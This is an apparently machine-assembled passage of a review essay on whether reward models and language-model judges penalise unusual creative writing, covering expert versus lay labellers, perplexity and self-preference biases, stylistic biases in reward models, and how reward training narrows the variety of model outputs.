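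There is good evidence that labellers choose more predictable answers somewhat more often than chance, and differences in rated correctness don't fully explain this. It is much less certain how much of the effect is a preference for familiarity itself. The analysis also averages over ordinary answers to ordinary requests and assumes that the effect is the same at every level of quality, so it doesn't show how labellers treat brilliant answers that surprise them. A direct test would have experts find pairs of equally good poems with very different surprise scores, then have ordinary labellers choose between them.

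### Where experts and other readers part

Experts and lay readers disagree about creative writing, sometimes reaching opposite judgements. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 language models. Non-experts rated the models' stories as more creative than the people's. Expert ratings generally agreed with automatic measures, which placed the models below the average person on novelty, surprise and diversity.

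*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger experiment with longer texts. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main US postgraduate degree in creative writing, and three chatbots each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which.

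In one condition the chatbots worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on an author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's excerpt.

| Chatbot and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
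| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For the writing quality of prompted chatbots, the experts' odds ratio is 0.13, and the paper describes their preference for human excerpts as six- to eight-fold. But the published percentages for fine-tuned models match the odds ratios only if each ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. On that basis, 0.13 means the experts chose the machine's excerpt about 27% of the time, preferring the human one by a little under three to one. The table's percentages for prompted chatbots come from the same calculation.

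The two groups' verdicts on the prompted chatbots' writing fall on opposite sides of 50%. Carelessness among the general readers can't explain this, because random choices would pull their result towards 50% but not past it. However, the general readers agreed with one another very little, with kappas of 0.08 to 0.26 in the whole experiment, against 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that general readers have diverse tastes.

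Clichés account for some of the experts' dislike. An automatic detector classified 97% of the prompted chatbots' excerpts as machine-written, and the more confident it was, the less the experts liked the excerpt. Stylistic features, above all the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that relationship. The general readers did not mark down machine-sounding text, which suggests that they tolerate clichés more than experts do and would give a writer less credit for avoiding them. But the human excerpts were not necessarily unconventional, so the experiment didn't measure a penalty for unconventional excellence.

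The fine-tuned results rule out the idea that experts simply favour human authors. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's books, the detector flagged only 3% of its excerpts as AI-written, and the experts chose them over trained writers' excerpts more often than not. Their preference on writing quality was modest, with an uncertainty range of about 52% to 63%. These excerpts were probably less like ordinary chatbot prose, but they imitated a voice that critics had already honoured. The experts may have rewarded either distinctiveness or a style they had learned to admire. An original voice that did not imitate a famous author would be a harder test of their judgement.

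### What this means for choosing labellers

A developer who wants a reward model to recognise literary quality has a strong reason to pay for expert readers. Suppose experts made 10% of the comparisons between human excerpts and prompted chatbots, and general readers made the rest. By the percentages in the table, the experts would be outvoted, as in the earlier example, and the chatbots would win on quality about 54% of the time. Experts would have to make about a quarter of the comparisons for the human excerpts to win half the time. Hiring more general readers would give a more precise estimate of how often they prefer the chatbots, currently 57%, but would not move it towards the experts' view.

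General readers aren't wrong about what they enjoy, and for a tool that writes birthday messages their choices may be the right standard.

Experts have biases too. The MFA-trained readers were also the writers in the experiment. None of them judged their own work, but they had similar training and perhaps a similar idea of good prose. High agreement among them could partly reflect that shared taste. A panel of poets, editors and critics from different traditions would probably agree less, as Diederich's readers did, but would be more likely to include someone who recognises an unfamiliar kind of excellence.

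A developer who dropped labellers for disagreeing with the others, as testing programmes do with graders, would tend to lose expert labellers first wherever they are a minority. It would be safer to show labellers some pairs of answers twice, to check whether they are consistent with themselves, and to record who made each choice. The developer could then see whether an unusual answer lost because nearly everyone thought it was weak, or because most readers disliked something that the best-qualified ones admired.

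## Direct tests of reward models and model judges on unusual writing

Researchers who test reward models and model judges rarely compare unusual and conventional texts of equal quality. They have mostly varied features that are easier to control, such as a text's predictability, author or length. Their results are evidence of a penalty for unusual writing only to the extent that quality stayed the same.

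### Predictable and unpredictable text

Language models that grade text tend to rate their own writing more highly. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced this bias to predictability. They measured each answer's perplexity, which converts the surprise score into an equivalent number of equally likely next tokens (a surprise score of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4). Nearly all the models they tested gave higher ratings to low-perplexity answers, and their ratings depended on perplexity more than people's did. A model's own text is easy for it to predict, so a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for its own writing.

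The comparison with people is useful, but it only partly controls for quality. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 70% of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it 70% of the time, while people who choose correctly three times out of four would choose it only 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). The perfect judge would seem to have a 10-point bias towards predictable text just because it made fewer mistakes. The 2024 judges were far from perfect, so this probably explains only some of the difference.

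Predictability doesn't explain all self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, nine open-weight judges still favoured their own, by a ratio of 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on medical questions, where 1 means no favouritism. The judges' own outputs rarely fell in the other three quarters, so the comparison is unreliable there.

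Post-training makes models' writing more predictable, and it might also lead them to reward predictable writing when they act as judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of open models with 7 billion parameters. Both have a public copy from each stage of training, starting with the base model. Each copy wrote very short stories for ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made, and then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

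Base models can't follow instructions, so the judges didn't have to write an answer. They received two stories followed by an unfinished sentence naming the better response, and the researchers read off the probability that the next token would be "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Then they fitted

probability of choosing story x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

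A negative b means the judge leaned towards the more predictable story when length was the same. The estimates for "better" were as follows.

| Training completed | OLMo-2 judge | Zephyr judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| Imitating example answers | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| Learning from ranked pairs | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | −0.069 | (no such stage) |

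These effects are small. The average pair that the OLMo-2 judges read differed in surprise by 0.40 per token. At that difference, the base model's lean moved its choice by 2.3 percentage points, and all of post-training added about half a point. Zephyr's estimates moved away from predictable stories. Results from only ten prompts are quite uncertain, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how much drift towards predictable stories they could have missed. Their upper bound was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

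This is a useful null result about training, but it doesn't show that the judges were fair to unpredictable stories. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, and because nobody rated the stories, those may have been the better ones. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so a judge that preferred stories by better-trained models would tend to choose predictable ones, whether or not predictability itself affected its choice. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, several of the estimates changed sign.

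A much larger problem appeared with the word "creative". As a basic check, each judge compared intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which text was better, every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two base models still chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time, but every trained judge failed the check. OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever text came first. Zephyr's judge, after learning from example answers, chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time.

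Nik Khah and Bahreini think this judge took "creative" to mean unusual, whether or not the text was good, which would mean it rewarded unusual writing instead of penalising it. A developer who used such a small judge to reward creativity could end up rewarding nonsense. The judges also couldn't reliably tell when a story answered a different prompt, even when the criterion was "better", so they would probably penalise a story little for taking its prompt in a strange direction.

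### When unpredictable text is broken

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried three ways of building a better-controlled test from pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They generated all the stories with Zephyr's final model.

When asked for an improbable story, the model wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, but the results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased surprise by 0.77 per token on average, but some of the stories stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that supposedly vanished centuries ago, and a character asks how it can be missing from the map. Pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ gave a smaller gap in surprise of 0.18.

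The two researchers then read eight pairs from the methods that worked, without knowing which story was which, and scored each story for coherence from 1 to 5. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, all with breaks in their logic, compared with one of the more predictable stories. The researchers considered the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs and more creative in six. They never showed these pairs to the judges, because a judge that chose the more predictable stories might have been right.

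Eight pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers picked four of them for their unusually wide gaps. But the problem affects any study that uses a surprise score to measure originality, because most sentences to which a language model assigns a low probability are not brilliant.

In a much larger study, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers came to a similar view. They read passages by people and by language models, and gave 8,618 ratings of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if the rater found it novel, sensible by itself and suited to its context. The researchers also measured how rare the wording was in collections of trillions of tokens.

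An increase of one standard deviation in the rarity of an expression's wording roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find it creative. Even so, about 91% of the ratings in the rarest quarter were not "creative". About a quarter of the creative expressions had more familiar wording than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer admired for what it revealed about the narrator.

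The same study suggests how a reward model could learn to penalise unusual wording. Rarer expressions suited their context as often as common ones in the human passages, but less often in passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. Reward models learn mainly from answers written by language models, where odd wording is more often a mistake. A reward model could learn this pattern accurately and then misapply it to good human writing, or to a newer model that uses odd words well. This would be another form of the base-rate problem. Saakyan and colleagues' data on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 were too limited to show whether those models had the same weakness.

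A good model judge might avoid this error by recognising which unusual expressions work. Given some examples, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 41 out of 100 at finding the expressions that writers considered novel, compared with 10 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a model's selections that are right with the share of the right expressions that it finds.) It scored much lower at finding expressions that didn't suit their context, with 13.5 against 2.3 for guessing. It could therefore find many novel expressions, but would have had trouble telling which ones worked.

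Saakyan and colleagues also used GPT-5 to identify novel expressions in a separate set of passages, and expert readers tended to prefer the passages in which it found more. A judge that rewarded those expressions would therefore have tended to favour the writing these experts liked.

### A reward model trained on experts' edits

Some of the best evidence against a general penalty for unusual writing comes from the Writing Quality Reward Model, which Tuhin Chakrabarty and two colleagues described in 2025. They trained it on pairs of AI-written passages and experts' edits of them, assuming that the edits were better.

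Saakyan and colleagues compared the reward model's scores with their professional writers' ratings. Expressions in higher-scoring passages were more likely to be rated creative (odds ratio 1.30) and appropriate to their context (odds ratio 1.33). On average, then, the model gave higher scores to passages that the writers found creative.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used the same reward model to test whether surprising writing is better. The human texts were stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Sui used open-weight language models to measure how surprising each sentence was given the preceding text, and the reward model to score the passage.

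For the human-written sentences, surprise and the quality score had an average rank correlation of 0.07. In 34% of the combinations of language model and dataset, the score rose with surprise up to about two standard deviations above the average, then fell. The paper's abstract says that uncertainty "strongly correlates" with quality, which seems inconsistent with a correlation of 0.07.

The figure is low partly because the quality score covered a passage of 150 to 400 words, while the surprise score covered only its last sentence. Even a superb last sentence could hardly change the passage's score. The peak is also uncertain, because two-thirds of the combinations had no significant peak and, if surprise followed a bell curve, only about 2.4% of sentences would lie beyond it.

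No readers scored these passages, so the study can't establish that surprising sentences are better. It does show that one reward model scored them slightly higher on average, and any decline began only at very high levels of surprise. That is evidence against a penalty for ordinary unpredictability in professional prose.

The training data may explain this. Experts who edit AI-written prose often remove clichés, so a reward model trained on their edits could learn to favour anything that sounds less like a chatbot. This would help many unconventional writers, but the model could still give a low score to excellent writing of a new kind that no editor had introduced into a chatbot's draft.

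### Human writing and AI writing

Other researchers have compared texts by people with texts by language models. AI prose is usually more predictable, so a judge that scores it higher might also score unusual work too low.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volunteers and a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated them from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Neither was told who wrote each story. The last column applies the penalty formula, treating the human stories as unusual and the AI stories as conventional.

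| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | Penalty for human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | −0.55 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | −0.27 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | −0.26 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | −0.17 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | +0.01 |

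People rated the two groups about equally novel, but the judge's novelty scores for them differed by 0.70. Subtracting the small difference in people's ratings leaves a gap of 0.55, about three times its standard error. Nine of the eleven qualities show a gap in the same direction. Overall creativity shows no gap, but the judge gave every AI story a 5 for it, so a larger difference was not possible on that scale.

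None of the stories came from Llama, so the judge can't simply have been scoring its own outputs higher. It seems to have given higher scores to AI prose in general. Its scores for all eleven qualities also fell as perplexity rose, most clearly for originality and novelty. This means it tended to give higher novelty scores to stories whose wording was more predictable to a language model.

People's ratings showed the same pattern more weakly, and some of the less predictable stories were probably worse. But the judge and the people disagreed about which stories were surprising. Their ratings of surprise for the human-written stories had a correlation of 0.01.

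This is close to a test for a penalty, because human ratings provide a check on quality. But the stories were ordinary, with an average human rating of about 3 for most qualities, and a judge that undervalues an average Reddit story might still recognise a superb one. Most of the raters were not experts, and each story had only slightly more than two raters on average. Most raters were native Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, which may have made them read more like AI prose. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts.

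In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban separated the effect of wording on automated originality scores from the effect of ideas. They compared answers from seven language models with answers from 30 people on a version of a common creativity test, which asks for unusual uses for an everyday object. Four automated tools scored the answers for originality. The language models' answers had a median advantage of 1.46 standard deviations. This fell to 0.80 when the researchers reworded those answers in a less wordy, more human style but kept the core ideas.

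Wording therefore accounted for a little under half of the advantage, unless the editing also removed details that were part of the ideas. Because the quality of the ideas stayed roughly the same, this is better evidence about style than a comparison of different stories. It shows that the tools gave too much credit to an AI-like style. People who describe their ideas plainly would lose ground to wordier rivals, whether their ideas were highly original or dull.

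#### What a judge knows about the author

Scores can also change when the text stays the same. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these, including a sonnet, a dream and a Cockney version. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version matched the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

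| Information about the authors | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Labels swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the language models' choices by 34 points and people's by 14. The effect remained when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so it didn't depend on Queneau's reputation.

This is compatible with the finding by Tutone and colleagues that a model judge favoured AI stories, because their judge saw no labels. A model judge could easily favour the style of AI text and still mark it down when it is labelled as AI-written. In both cases, the judge is responding to something other than quality.

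The results without labels are more relevant to unconventional work. Queneau is a celebrated experimental writer, and the language models chose his versions over GPT-4's about half the time. That shows no penalty if experts considered the two sets equally good, but if they thought Queneau's were much better, the models underrated him, though perhaps no more than people did. The question was also about matching a style rather than writing well. GPT-4's versions were in the same strange styles as Queneau's, so the two sets may not have differed much in how unusual they were.

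#### Dialects and other languages

The averages in that study pool all 30 styles, so they don't show whether the models mistook the dialect in the Cockney passage for errors. The closest evidence concerns whole languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave a model judge pairs of answers in English and Chinese. Across pairings of languages, the judge's preferences had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, so it tended to prefer the text that was easier to predict. But perplexity didn't fully explain the judge's bias toward English, because when the difference in perplexity was the same, it was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English answer.

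A judge might score dialect lower both because it is harder to predict and because it looks unlike the language the judge handles best. But a Cockney story is much closer to standard English than a Chinese answer is, so the size of any effect could be very different.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models have shown strong preferences for some features of ordinary chatbot answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features, including padding, lists and technical terms. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and used a language model to add more of it while trying to change nothing else. Three people then judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three model judges.

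The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5% of the time. People also liked lists, so the models disagreed with them there in only about 15% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

One of the study's examples compares a specific explanation of how exercise reduces diabetes risk with a vague list of general benefits. A writer who makes one precise point could score lower than one who lists several vague ones. But people usually thought the added features made the answers worse, so these are mostly cases of weak answers scoring too high.

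The problem may have started in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, human labellers had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. This reduced the models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

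Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can also create a bias against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where length doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. They compared incorrect answers with correct ones of about 170 words, then with wordier versions of the correct ones, averaging 477 words. An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length.

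This result is well controlled, and it means that a long, digressive writer could now be worse off than a brief one. The researchers also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, because incorrect answers without the phrase often beat the correct ones. A reward model with this bias might penalise a hesitant voice in a story even where it suits the character.

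In another experiment, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested whether reward models are sensitive to the styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they compared the probability assigned by one language model with those assigned by a panel of others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. A positive correlation means that answers that sound more like that language model tend to get higher rewards.

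The average size of the correlations was only about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Squaring these figures gives about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. Some language models probably write better answers than others, and the researchers didn't hold quality constant, so the correlations show that rewards are associated with recognisable styles, but not how much of that association is unfair. Because some correlations were negative, sounding like a well-known chatbot isn't always an advantage.

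### How accurately they judge stories

Tests of accuracy use a much broader measure of quality, which is which of two texts readers preferred. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit votes on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, balanced so that the longer story won as often as the shorter one. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time, while small open models agreed 56% to 60% of the time. Reward models that the researchers had trained on similar pairs reached 78%.

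The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the stories voters preferred often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to score such surprises highly. But twist endings are a convention on a short-story forum, so a story without one might be more unusual there.

Reward models that generated a short argument before choosing reached 72%, compared with 78% for those that gave a verdict directly.

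*Beyond Correctness* found much weaker performance when differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length between the paired texts were removed. On 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese, ordinary reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and model judges without special training 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models that produced written reasoning did considerably better, in contrast with the LitBench result, but their performance varied a lot between genres.

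The two tests differ partly because LitBench's best reward models had trained on stories from the same forum, while the reward models in *Beyond Correctness* had general training. Those general models seem to have had very little information about which text was better once grammar and length no longer indicated it. A scorer with so little information can't reward excellence of any kind, so its low accuracy doesn't by itself show that it penalises unusual writing.

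A breakdown by type of story would be more informative than the overall figures, which can't show whether accuracy differs between conventional and unusual stories. If a reward model was right about 80% of the pairs in which a conventional story won and 60% of those in which an unusual one did, the difference would at least suggest a penalty.

### Exceptions that reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, came closest to such a breakdown by asking which choices a reward model can predict only if it has seen them before. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different parts of a dataset of human preferences. Each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

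memorisation = (average probability of the user's choice for copies that trained on the pair) − (the same average for copies that did not)

If those probabilities were 0.9 and 0.3, the memorisation score would be 0.6. The reward model would have learned the right answer for that pair but nothing that helped it predict the choice otherwise.

On pairs they hadn't been trained on, the reward models relied heavily on simple clues, giving higher rewards to longer and more complex answers and to answers that did what the user asked. In one of the two datasets, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores were often those where the user preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word. Copies trained on such a pair could score the brief answer higher, but the others tended to favour the longer one.

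Adding good unusual work to the training data might therefore reduce any penalty less than developers hope. A reward model might memorise each new example as an exception and still misjudge other unusual answers. It is unknown whether this happens with excellent creative writing, because both datasets consist of ordinary chatbot conversations. The main experiment also used a model with only 1 billion parameters, though a smaller trial with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

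Some of these exceptions are also impossible to predict. Suppose 60% of users prefer the longer of two answers. A reward model that estimated this split exactly would score the longer answer higher, and would be wrong about the 40% who prefer the shorter one. Verhoeven and colleagues compared the reward models with individual users' choices, so they would count these cases as errors even though the model had judged the average preference correctly.

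### Which results show a penalty

The main tests compare as follows.

| What differed | Check on quality | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of chatbot answers | People's choices | A possible penalty, though people's errors could explain some of it |
| Predictability of stories, at each stage of training | None by people | Almost no added taste for predictable stories |
| Surprise in professional prose | None by people | Slightly higher rewards for surprise |
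| Human or AI authorship of stories | Ratings, mostly by non-experts | A taste for AI prose, including lower novelty scores for human stories |
| Human or AI wording of an idea | Same core idea | A taste for AI wording |
| Authorship label | Identical text | A bias for or against named types of author |
| Added jargon or vagueness | People's choices | Inflated scores for weaker answers |
| Brief or long answer | Individual users' choices | A penalty for brevity in some chatbot answers |

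None of these results fully meets the definition of a penalty. The novelty scores in Tutone and colleagues' study come closest for creative writing, since people rated the two groups about equally and the judge did not. But human stories on Reddit are not necessarily unusual, and few of them were excellent. Wataoka and colleagues measured something closer to unusualness, but in everyday answers rather than literary ones.

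The experiments that controlled quality most tightly, by rewording ideas or changing labels, show the clearest biases. They also provide the least evidence about unusual work, because their texts differed in style or supposed authorship. A preference for AI wording will hurt a conventional writer with a plain style as much as an unconventional writer who avoids such wording.

The evidence against a penalty is incomplete too. Nik Khah and Bahreini's result is a good reason to doubt that post-training gives small judges a strong preference for predictable stories. The reward model trained on experts' edits gave somewhat higher scores to creative and surprising prose. Neither result rules out low scores for a few brilliant texts that differ from everything in the training data.

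A direct test would be affordable. Researchers could ask panels of experts to assemble 400 pairs of excellent texts on the same prompts. In each pair, one text would be much stranger than the other, and the panel would be evenly split on which is better. An unbiased judge would choose the conventional text about half the time, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be hard to attribute to chance. Adding pairs of equally bad texts would help identify the cause of any bias.

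## What training on these scores does to creative writing and variety

Training on a reward model's scores can turn a slight preference into a nearly absolute one. In the earlier example with expert and ordinary labellers, the group as a whole chose an unusual answer over a conventional one 45% of the time, so the unusual answer's reward was 0.20 lower. A language model that matched those preferences would write the unusual kind 45% of the time. But training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, so the unusual kind can almost disappear.

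### How a small gap in reward grows

Developers usually restrain this process with a reference model, a copy of the language model that they save before reward training starts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard goal as maximising

average reward − β × D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how much that movement costs. The exact solution is

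new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When two answers are compared, Z cancels out, and training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(gap / β).

With a gap of −0.20 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(−2), so the odds of the unusual answer fall to about 14% of their original value. Halving β squares the multiplier, so the odds fall to about 2% of their original value. The table assumes that a fifth of the answers were unusual before training.

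| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of unusual answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to answers that the reward model favours. A reward model fitted to the experts alone would have scored the unusual answer 2.20 higher than the conventional one. With β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the unusual answer's odds by more than three billion, and the conventional answer would almost never appear. Training on the experts' preferences would therefore change which kind of writing survives, but it would not restore variety.

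Xiao and colleagues point out that without the reference model, the best strategy would be to give the majority's answer every time, even if the majority were only 51%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the β term only opposes it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the damage has a limit. At the optimum, an answer keeps some probability if the reference model gave it any. That probability can still be tiny, so an unusual poem might appear only once in a million attempts. Training that stops early will not reach the optimum, so the real losses can be smaller than the table suggests.

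### Familiar text and the reference model's habits

Rewards may also favour familiar text for its own sake, which is the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated from human ratings. Their equation adds α log π_ref(y | x) to an answer's true reward, where π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for answer y to prompt x. Putting this into the solution above gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r_true + α log π_ref(y | x)) / β)

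where π* is the trained model's probability and ∝ means "is proportional to". Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, this simplifies to

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true / β)

With no bias, the exponent is 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so training squares each old probability before rescaling them. Two equally good answers that started at odds of 4 to 1 end up at 16 to 1.

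Squaring a model's probabilities makes unusual writing much rarer, because there are many ways to be unusual and each is improbable. Suppose a model can write 10 conventional stories, each with a probability of 5%, and 100 unusual ones, each with a probability of 0.5%. Half of its stories are then unusual. If all 110 are equally good, squaring their probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% reduces the unusual share to 9%.

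A better unusual answer can still overcome the bias. If it starts at odds of 1 to 4 against a conventional answer, with an exponent of 2 and β = 0.1, it needs a lead of about 0.28 in true reward to become as likely as the conventional one, which means readers would have to prefer it only 57% of the time. Nobody knows how large the exponent is in practice, because the published estimate of α does not fit directly into this formula.

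The trained model also keeps the reference model's biases when the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues show that, for a pair of answers and β = 1, the trained model's preference is proportional to the reference model's preference multiplied by the readers'. If the reference model and the readers both favour apples over oranges by 70% to 30%, the trained model favours apples by 84% to 16%. In the extreme case, the reference model gives one answer a probability near zero, and the readers' preference for it has almost no effect. They call this preference collapse.

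For example, suppose the reference model writes the conventional answer 90% of the time, but readers prefer the unusual one 60% of the time. The trained model writes the unusual answer only 14% of the time with β = 1, but more than 86% of the time with β = 0.1. Developers cannot solve both problems just by adjusting β, because raising it keeps the output closer to the reference model's and lowering it exaggerates the majority's preference.

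Xiao and colleagues looked for this problem in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated pairs of answers at random, the reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra word makes a particular text less probable. If so, the result overstates the danger to whole kinds of writing, because many long stories can together have a substantial probability even though each one is improbable.

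Their remedy drops the reference model and rewards the language model for spreading its probability over more answers. In theory, the unusual answer with a gap of −0.20 would then appear 45% of the time, the same rate at which readers chose it. But the first version made OPT-1.3B produce text with a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary reward training, which suggests that much of it was nonsense. The revised version protects variety only among answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and applies the usual penalty to the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. However, the most unusual writing is the most likely to be left unprotected.

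### Where variety disappears during training

Early reports wrongly blamed reward training for repetitive output from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus, described how the model gave nearly the same evasive answer every time it was asked "are bugs real?" and strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. Janus later added a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback (reward training based on people's choices) on that model, so some other method had made it repetitive.

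The post is still useful as a description of behaviour, and it shows that collapse can involve more than sharpening the base model's distribution. Under the typicality formula, equally good answers stay in the order the base model ranked them, but the model's ranking of random numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed its stock answer about bugs.

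Zhang and colleagues later measured variety after each stage of training Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They had each version continue poems and scored how much the continuations of each poem differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after it had imitated example answers and 10.8% after it had also learned from preferences. The imitation stage accounts for about 70% of the total loss, but each stage removed about half of the variety present when it began.

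Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on average. The Think version reasons before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

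| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think model lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference data. The example answers it was trained to imitate came from only two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues think is why the loss was so large. The Instruct model started from the Think model as it stood after imitation training, then trained on answers from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Imitation can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that it can do either, depending on the model and the data.

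These results limit how much of the sameness can be attributed to reward models. The preference stage in both Tulu and Olmo used direct preference optimisation, which aims for the same optimum as training against a reward model but doesn't need a separate one. Olmo's reinforcement learning used answers that a program could check. However, the example answers in the imitation stage came from models that had already been post-trained, including GPT-4, so some of the loss of variety in that stage may be an indirect effect of other developers' rewards.

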